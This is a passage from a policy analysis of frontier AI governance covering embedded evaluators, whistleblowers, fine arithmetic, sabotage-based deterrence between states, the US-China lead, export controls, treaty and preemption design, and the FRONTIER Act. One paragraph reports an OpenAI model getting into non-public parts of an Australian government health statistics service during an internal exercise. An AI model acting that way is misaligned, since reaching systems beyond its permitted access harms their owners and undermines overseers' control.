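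These evaluators assess risk with the companies' voluntary consent. They can't order anyone to stop, and a company planning to break a rule could exclude the relevant project from the agreed access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A law could require access and attach consequences to the findings, as Amodei proposes.

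### Employees who report breaches

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its verification methods. Employees may know things that monitoring equipment can't detect, such as why a company started a training run or whether it misled an auditor. Training a frontier model also takes many people, so a secret project would have many possible informants.

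Governments can introduce legal protection for whistleblowers quickly and at little cost. But New York's law includes none, and American protections don't cover an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know what is happening. Whistleblowers can also expose trade secrets, though a confidential channel to a regulator would limit the damage.

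### What a breach would cost a company

Detection matters little if the penalty is trivial. The table compares the largest fines with the revenue of two companies: the imagined developer, at $10 billion a year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about $350 billion in 2024.

| Fine | Share of $10 billion | Share of $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
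| New York and Illinois: $3 million per repeat violation | 0.03% | 0.0009% |
| Hawley's bill: at least $1 million a day, for a year | 3.65% | 0.1% |
| EU: up to 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% | 3% |

Alphabet earned $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. Only the EU's fine grows with the company, and for Alphabet it could reach $10.5 billion.

Even a large fine may not be enough. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if:

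expected gain > probability of being caught × penalty

Suppose the imagined developer could gain $500 million by ignoring a waiting period, and inspectors catch half of all breaches. To deter the breach, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, more than three times the EU's maximum for a company of that size. If inspectors caught 90%, a penalty of about $556 million would be enough. Better detection therefore allows lighter penalties, but fines based on a small percentage of revenue still look too low to deter breaches that give a developer a real lead.

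Blocking a release works better because it removes part of the gain. The imagined developer earns about $27 million a day, so losing even a tenth of its sales would cost more than the minimum daily fine in Hawley's bill. The Commerce Department showed in June that a government can block a release within hours. The EU can cut off access to its own market, which is a weaker penalty whose effect depends on how much the company sells there. Neither measure stops a company from using its model internally, so both are poor penalties for breaking a rule about research.

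Executives have to serve a prison sentence themselves and can't pass it on to shareholders. Prison suits deliberate acts, such as hiding a training run or lying to inspectors, much better than the loosely defined offences in Sanders's bill.

Dissolving a company is the most severe penalty and probably the least believable threat. Dissolution also wouldn't delete the model. Unless officials secured the weights, another company could buy them along with the chips and hire the staff.

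Cutting off a company's chip supply directly limits what it can train next. The penalty works slowly because the company keeps the chips it already has, and smuggling or remote rental would weaken it. It would be most useful against repeated breaches, after blocking a release had dealt with the immediate danger.

### When the offender is a state

A government that runs a secret project won't fine itself or imprison its own officials. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher form of enforcement.

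*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable. They could respond by spying on the project, then secretly disrupting its training runs, and finally attacking its data centres. Under this threat, no state would gain by trying to race ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, the paper proposes that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

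Its main attraction is that it doesn't require a treaty or trust. It could also restrain the US and China, which other countries have almost no other way to punish.

The first difficulty is detection, because a research breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, may look like ordinary activity at a data centre. METR found much of the evidence ambiguous even with Anthropic's cooperation. A foreign spy agency would usually know less and might have to decide faster, so it could miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project.

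Sabotage also risks escalation. A government might not know who had damaged its training run, or might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could bring retaliation. AI Frontiers lists sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail, but warns that retaliatory sabotage could spiral into a broader conflict. Sabotage may also achieve little, since a project with backup copies could restart within weeks.

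Supporters can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may decide not to try. This works best against a cautious government in no hurry, and less well against one that thinks its rival is about to win, because waiting then looks dangerous too.

Under a treaty, governments would agree in advance on what counts as a breach, and inspectors would gather evidence before anyone acted. Members could then start with sanctions or a halt to chip sales. MIRI's draft keeps attacks on facilities as a last resort, so the threat of force would remain, but a mistaken attack would be less likely. The treaty's weak point is a breach by the US or China, since either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and threats, as it would without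 a treaty. But a refusal to admit inspectors would be a much clearer warning than anything spies could infer from a facility's electricity use.

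## Whether limits can hold without China

Inspectors and penalties can restrain only those countries that have accepted a limit. Opponents of American limits argue that a country that slows its own AI companies loses ground to one that doesn't, and the rival they usually have in mind is China. To conclude that the US should accept no limits, someone has to believe four things:

- The US lead is too short to give up any of it.
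- China would carry on at full speed.
- Whoever is ahead gains a decisive advantage.
- The two governments can't reach an agreement that each could check.

If any of these is wrong, the US has some room to slow down.

### How far behind China is

In August, the AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months, and Amodei thinks it is rarely more than 6 to 12. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Seven weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) had put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Western outlets such as ABC News, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), also described the gap as closing.

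These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the same gap in scores can represent different lengths of time. A 3% gap equals nine months of progress if the best American score rises by 4% a year, but only three months if it rises by 12%. Scores also bunch together once models get most of a test right, and comparisons of released models leave out any models that American companies are using only internally.

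tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap matters less than what the gap would become if the US slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the US. The American sources include smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from US models. Some of that help would dry up if American progress slowed.

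A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose both countries now advance at the same pace, and the US then slows to a fraction *s* of that pace. Let *L* be the US lead in months, and *h* the share of China's progress that doesn't depend on new American progress:

China's new pace = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*

months until China catches up = *L* ÷ (*h* × (1 − *s*))

delay gained by then = *L* ÷ *h*

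If the US leads China by nine months and halves its pace, and China's progress doesn't depend at all on US progress, China catches up after 18 months. The US makes nine months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown has delayed US progress by nine months. A full stop would produce the same delay before China caught up, and a gentler slowdown would spread it over a longer period.

| Share of China's progress that is independent | Delay from a 4-month lead | Delay from a 9-month lead | Delay from a 12-month lead |
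|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 36 months | 48 months |

Nobody has measured what share of China's AI progress is independent of the US. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted US would put that share between a third and two thirds. The model probably overstates how much a US slowdown would hold China back, because smuggled chips would keep working whatever American companies did, and Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models until they caught up. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out this copying, known as distillation, because it may matter a lot and looks fixable.

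Some of the limits in earlier sections would cause delays shorter than America's lead over China. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the main milestones by two to five months. A 15% cap on research compute, which might slow progress by a year, would use up a nine-month lead unless at least a quarter of China's progress depended on America's. Under any of these figures, a halt lasting decades can't work unless China joins it.

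### Whether chips can lengthen the lead

The US could also try to lengthen its lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the US can control in its gap with China. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. Liang also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

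Those remarks are good evidence that the controls hurt, since Liang had little reason to advertise a weakness. They are weaker evidence that the controls will still hurt in 2027, because China is building up its own chip industry. Some technology also gets past the controls. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had got through.

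### What China regulates and what it says

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion. This gives officials more control over the release of a chatbot than any US statute does. The measures cover political content as well as safety, but they have no compute threshold and exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore train a very large model and use it internally without falling under the measures, much as an American company could under Hawley's testing bill.

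Abroad, Beijing has called for more cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and emphasized helping developing countries share in the technology. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This official account mentions no halt, cap or slower pace.

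China's government reacted angrily to the most prominent American plan for a slowdown, Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it.

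None of this settles whether China would keep racing if the US slowed down. Xi gave up nothing by making his remarks, and China would gain from an American slowdown whether or not it planned to join. But the ministry was objecting to the chip controls, so its reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits, which no US administration has made.

### Whether being first is decisive

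Feith told senators that AI will drive economic growth, innovation and military affairs, and that America must win the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among US policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins outright, because they can use that lead for strategic gain.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei does more to assert the danger of a Chinese lead than to demonstrate it. He asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees little reason to assume that the US would still control it.

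The claim that being first is decisive is hard to answer. A lead of a few months could matter in hacking, where the side with the better model can find and fix its own security flaws first. It would be decisive in every area only if progress became so fast that a few months separated two very different levels of capability. AI that improves itself could cause progress like that, and it is also what Amodei, Lifland and MIRI's researchers most fear losing control of. So the claim is most plausible when winning the race would also be most dangerous for the winner, who could lose control of the AI.

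### Four answers to the race argument

Amodei would slow development by no more than the lead over China and keep export controls in place while seeking coordination with China. The arithmetic above supports a delay of several months, and perhaps the extra year or two he hopes for, if the controls work and companies stop distillation. But the controls also make an agreement harder to reach. A government can bargain while it applies pressure, as both sides did throughout the Cold War, but it usually has to be willing to ease the pressure in return for something, and Amodei doesn't want to trade the controls away.

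Lifland thinks the risk can't become very small without many years of slowdown, more than any plausible US lead would cover. A nine-month lead, for example, could give the US five years only if no more than 15% of China's progress were independent. He would therefore have the US pause first and then negotiate, accepting either his group's Plan A or MIRI's treaty as the outcome. A pause would show China that the US is serious more credibly than a speech could, because the US would be giving something up. But if China could catch up in a year, negotiators would have only about that long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate. The US and Russia negotiated the New START nuclear treaty in roughly a year, but they had decades of arms-control experience to build on.

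MIRI's researchers propose that the US and China agree to halt and then do so together. Neither would have to give up its position first, which greatly weakens the race argument. But companies would keep training during the talks, and the draft requires far more inspection than either government has shown any sign of accepting. Miotti's recent essay is closer to Lifland's position, since he wants the US to ban superintelligence at home as well as negotiate.

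Opponents of the bills in Congress would set no such limits. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praises Trump's instincts on the race and treats even Amodei's pacing as a mistake. The argument that slowing down helps China is strong against the pause in Sanders's bill, which would start whatever China did and could last for years. It is much weaker against a short waiting period, and it has almost no force against audits or embedded evaluators, which needn't slow a company much. Racing also does little to preserve a lead if China can steal or distil each new model, so people who think the lead is vital have good reason to support strict security rules for American labs.

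### The hotline, the G20 and the UN

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

During the September state visit, the US and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*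 (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

The channel is a sensible idea, but most of the details are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

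A government could easily mistake another country's AI accident for a deliberate attack. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June, though the company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of the model or an American agency had sent it. A working hotline might prevent a serious mistake, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training the model.

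Britain has been seeking a compact on AI among the G20 countries. The G20 works by consensus and can't make law, so one member could block the text, and a member that signed it could later ignore it. The United States, which hosts the Miami summit, is also hard to persuade. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed global regulation of AI.

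The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence and report each year, but they can't prescribe policy. In February 2026, the US voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still help governments negotiate a later treaty, because they will struggle to agree on a threshold if they disagree about the facts.

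| Arrangement | What it provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel | A way to send alerts | Nobody, as no published rule requires an alert |
| G20 compact | A political commitment, if members agree | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly assessments of the evidence | Nobody |
| China's generative AI measures | Checks before public release | Companies serving the public in mainland China |
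| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including Chinese ones |

### Whether other countries can act together

The last row of the table shows that other countries can regulate developers that sell in their markets, even if the United States and China haven't acted. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has the same duties as an American one, so the EU can apply some rules to both. But it can't stop either company from training a model at home.

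Countries in the chip supply chain have more direct leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and South Korea produces most of the fast memory they need. If their governments acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power in both the US and China. That would be a drastic step for countries that depend on the US for defence, and it wouldn't affect chips that companies already own. They could more realistically use their leverage to help enforce a US-China deal, by tracking new chips and refusing to supply a country that cheats.

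Amodei's June essay proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that this is too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including rivals' data centres, and a coalition of allies can't give them that. Ryan also thinks countries are unlikely to follow rules they had no part in writing, especially developing countries whose weak health systems and cyber defences leave them badly exposed.

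Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards included rivals as well as friends. He concedes that verification can fail. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work, and the talks collapsed. He sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early. He would begin with a General Assembly process on verification, give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards, and eventually let a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition restrict the most dangerous systems.

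A coalition without China can't verify what China does. But a limit on large training runs needs far fewer members than a treaty on biological weapons, because few countries have the chips. A process open to every UN member might take longer than the US lead lasts. The US and China could agree on limits first and soon afterwards give other countries a say in the standards and a share of the benefits, though governments left out of the first round would have reason to doubt that this would follow.

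## Making national rules consistent with the proposals

A deal between the United States and China wouldn't bind OpenAI or DeepSeek until each government had written it into its own law. With or without a treaty, any new limit also has to fit in with or replace the rules that Congress, state legislatures, the EU and the companies themselves have already made or drafted.

### Which proposals fit together

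Some proposals would create agencies that could carry out others. If the US joined MIRI's treaty, the federal government would have to review companies' training plans and reject those above the cap. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in Sanders's bill could do this, since the bill would already require companies to send it their plans.

Some of the proposed rules have to take effect in a certain order. A waiting period does little if nobody outside the company can see which model its researchers are using, so embedded evaluators should start work before it begins. SB 27 gets the order wrong, because independent checks on its research cap would begin 18 months after the cap does.

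Some proposals conflict. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". A model that does meet them could presumably be released, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit a superintelligent model regardless of its test results.

A permission requirement and a ban conflict only if they cover the same model. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring permission between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and banning everything above that. Sanders's bill does not avoid it, because it would give companies charters to build advanced AI while forbidding any system that greatly accelerates AI research. A company could therefore hold a valid charter and still break the law by possessing the model it had built.

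### What a president could do without Congress

The Institute for Law & AI wrote *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* while Biden's 2023 executive order was still in force. The memo concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but that some existing US laws could authorize parts of it.

The most promising is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over private industry for national defence. Biden's order apparently relied on one section, which lets the government demand information. Another section lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The memo suggests that AI labs could use this section to agree on how fast to grow their training runs. They could presumably agree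 on a waiting period in the same way, though any lab could decline to join.

A third part of the Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions. The memo calls this "unprecedentedly aggressive", and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Congress had last renewed the Act only until September 2025, so any plan that relies on it depends on another renewal.

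Export controls can stop a company from sharing a model with foreign nationals, as Anthropic found in June. They don't stop Americans from training one, and they generally don't cover published software, including open-weight models. A president can therefore encourage a waiting period or obstruct a particular company, but has no clear power to impose a general waiting period or cap.

### Two limits and four sets of rules

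The table shows what would have to change for a 60-day waiting period and a 10^24 FLOP cap to bind.

| Rules | 60-day waiting period | Cap at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | A statute saying which models must wait, when the clock starts and which research it covers | A statute with a ban, permits for smaller runs, inspections and criminal penalties |
| State laws | A new clause in the existing laws, unless Congress forbids it | Lower thresholds, so that existing duties still apply to new models |
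| EU AI Act | An amendment covering the internal use of unreleased models | An amendment covering training itself, or separate national laws |
| Company safety frameworks | The wait, with records of which model did which work | A fixed ceiling, however good the company's safeguards are |

The starting date may be the hardest part of the waiting period to draft, because companies keep improving a model after its main training run. If every update restarted the waiting period, a company that updated its model each month could never use the latest version for research. If updates never restarted it, the company could finish a weak version early and improve it during the wait. A reasonable compromise would be to restart the waiting period when an update raises the model's score on an agreed set of tests by more than a fixed amount.

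Among pending bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to granting such a power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so together they could hold a model back for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, more than a third of what the hypothetical developer in the earlier comparison earns each day, and people who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

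These orders would normally also cover models later trained on the restricted model's outputs, including the small copies that most compute thresholds miss. But they wouldn't amount to a waiting period, which applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, because the secretary would need evidence against each model.

The bill could interfere with a later waiting-period law. It makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of June's improvised export-control letter, at least when officials cite such a risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it "expressly refers to this section". If Congress later let an agency extend the 60 days for a model that looked dangerous, but the new law didn't mention the emergency-order section, the company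 could argue that the extension was invalid.

States could act sooner. California could add a 60-day wait to SB 53. If a company wrote such a wait into its own framework, California would already require the company to follow it until the company changed the framework. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that states have the staff and expertise for such complicated regulation. He also warns that constitutional limits might stop a New York financial regulator from closely supervising software companies in California.

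Under the cap, no new model could legally reach the states' threshold of 10^26 or the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the main safety duties in those laws would apply only to models that already existed. To supervise the largest models still allowed, legislators would have to lower those thresholds below 10^24.

Voluntary frameworks are a plausible first step towards the waiting period, because a company could adopt it unilaterally and stay in business, as Anthropic's shorter version shows. They are not a plausible first step towards the cap, because a company that adopted it unilaterally would fall behind the frontier.

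### How much development the EU Act leaves out

Several exemptions in the AI Act leave development partly or wholly outside it:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
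- Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, suggests that the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The gap is smaller for a company that plans to sell in Europe. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise to assess risks during development. But a company that never releases its model in Europe can probably avoid nearly all of these obligations.

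Using a model to build its successor is harder to classify. The Commission could argue that this use is essential to the product the company will eventually sell, while the company could call it pre-release research. A 60-day wait shouldn't depend on how that dispute is resolved, so EU legislators would need to list the internal use of models for AI research as a regulated activity and make an exception to Article 2(8).

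The cap would require a bigger change. The Commission can revise the 10^25 figure by itself, but that only changes which models the existing duties apply to and can't create a ban. The Act also rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market, which is an awkward basis for banning a model that nobody intends to sell, so member states might have to pass the ban themselves. Amending the Act would also take time. The Digital Omnibus, which mostly relaxed or delayed duties, took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

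### A precedent from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide than most arms treaties to how a training cap could become domestic law, because it regulates private industry as well as armies. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids governments to do, and to set up a national authority.

The United States did this in stages:

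1. It signed the treaty in January 1993, and the Senate approved ratification in April 1997.
2. In October 1998, Congress passed an implementing act, which made it a crime for anyone to make or possess a chemical weapon and gave inspectors a legal right to enter private plants.
3. At the end of 1999, the Commerce Department issued regulations telling companies what to declare. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain widely used chemicals, for example, has to report it.

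A training cap could follow the same pattern, with the limit set in FLOP instead of tonnes. Congress would make it a crime to use more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and a department would issue permits, collect declarations and accompany foreign inspectors.

The treaty's members can also update its lists of chemicals without renegotiating the whole text. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, after a 2018 attack in Britain that used one. An AI treaty would need a similar way to update its thresholds.

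The precedent is also discouraging in some ways. The US took nearly seven years to go from signing the treaty to issuing regulations. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in that time. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. If Congress made the same exceptions for AI, China would have good reason to ask for equal ones.

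The US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons so broadly that prosecutors used it against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the act didn't cover her conduct. A law that made it a crime to "greatly accelerate" AI research would probably produce similar disputes, so a numerical threshold like 10^24, though crude, has an advantage here.

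### Federal floors and ceilings

Preemption means federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Suppose Congress required a 30-day waiting period and California required 60. If the federal law set only a minimum, companies under California's law would have to wait 60 days, but if it barred states from requiring more, 30 days would be enough everywhere.

The Trump administration has wanted a federal ceiling on state AI laws for some time. According to CSIS, a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. EPIC is right that a president can't cancel a state law by order, but a federal agency sometimes can, though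 only with authority from Congress.

Congress has considered three main versions:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What would replace them | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Almost nothing | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Federal safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | 3 years |
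| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Federal versions of these, plus emergency orders | No end date |

Congress dropped the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Congress rarely displaces state law without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. The next attempt was a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

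Opponents weren't satisfied. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it worse than nothing. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which states lose only the powers that federal law replaces.

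The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and others like them. Bullock now calls the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (*What They're Saying*, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan).

The clause still has two problems. It blocks state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new. It would also take effect immediately, while companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so states could lose their rules up to a year before the federal ones applied. The research institute AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, which would be an easy fix for the second problem.

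SB 27 shows why the exact wording matters. The June draft would probably have blocked California's research cap and waiting period for three years, since both regulate development. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow both, because neither is a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But it would probably block the compute reports and independent checks that California would need to find violators and enforce the cap.

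The White House and OpenAI are the main supporters of a ceiling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework described preemption in far more detail than its thresholds, its measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. Amodei wants a floor in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, but at most a very narrow version on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the opposite by protecting state child-safety laws and displacing state rules on catastrophic risk.

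Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This makes the federal rule weaker on whistleblowers than the state rules it replaces, so a federal ceiling is harder to defend.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but no action since the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, and the full text is to follow. The bill will lapse in early January, as will Sanders's bills.

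### Tools for keeping the rules aligned

Shared definitions are the simplest tool. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as the three state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its definition of a safety incident is better because it includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as an incident. The Act also measures company size differently. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years would count as a large developer under the federal bill but would not face the main duties in any of the three states.

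Regulators can also recognise one another's evaluations, so that a company doesn't have to repeat the same test for each one. SB 53 has a small version of this, which lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

Recognising another regulator's verdict is riskier, because the two may use different standards. The FRONTIER Act treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model should bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe:

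expected loss = 0.10 × $1 trillion = $100 billion

The benefits are five times the expected loss, so the model could pass. MIRI's researchers would halt development over a 10% chance of a worse outcome, and a European regulator might well refuse the model too. Governments could share test results fairly easily, but each should decide for itself how much risk to accept.

A conditional start date could ease the fear of acting alone. Congress could pass a training cap now that takes effect once China has adopted an equal one and inspectors have confirmed it. Treaties often work this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. The conditions need to be specific, though, or a president who disliked the cap could block it by never certifying that China had met them.

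Sunset dates make a law expire unless legislators renew it. They suit preemption, because three years is a long time in AI and Congress may find that it blocked the wrong state laws. They are much less suitable for a training ban, because countries could stockpile chips and wait for the ban to expire.

Finally, legislators can let officials update a law's numbers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but never lower it. The bill requires them to take better algorithms into account, yet better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would solve the problem.

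All of this assumes an office able to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill uses a single line of its definitions to create the under secretary who would write its rules and license its auditors.

### Who should set the pace

Under most of these plans, a few officials or executives would decide how fast AI develops. The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose giving a central role to a global citizens' assembly (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. In a typical citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations.

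They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, so each needs assurance that the others will stay, not a ruler to force them.

The size of the group matters a lot. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 1, and each of the other hunters stays with probability *q*. With *n* hunters, staying is the better choice if:

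3 × *q*^(*n* − 1) > 1

*q* has to be above 33% with two hunters and above 80% with six. Six AI companies would therefore need much more assurance about one another than two governments would, which is an argument for governments to reach an agreement first. Like Martin and Kelly's argument for mutual restraint, the comparison fails if one side expects to win the race safely.

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness every side trusts. Embedded evaluators provide some verification, but the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. The assembly is meant to be more credible.

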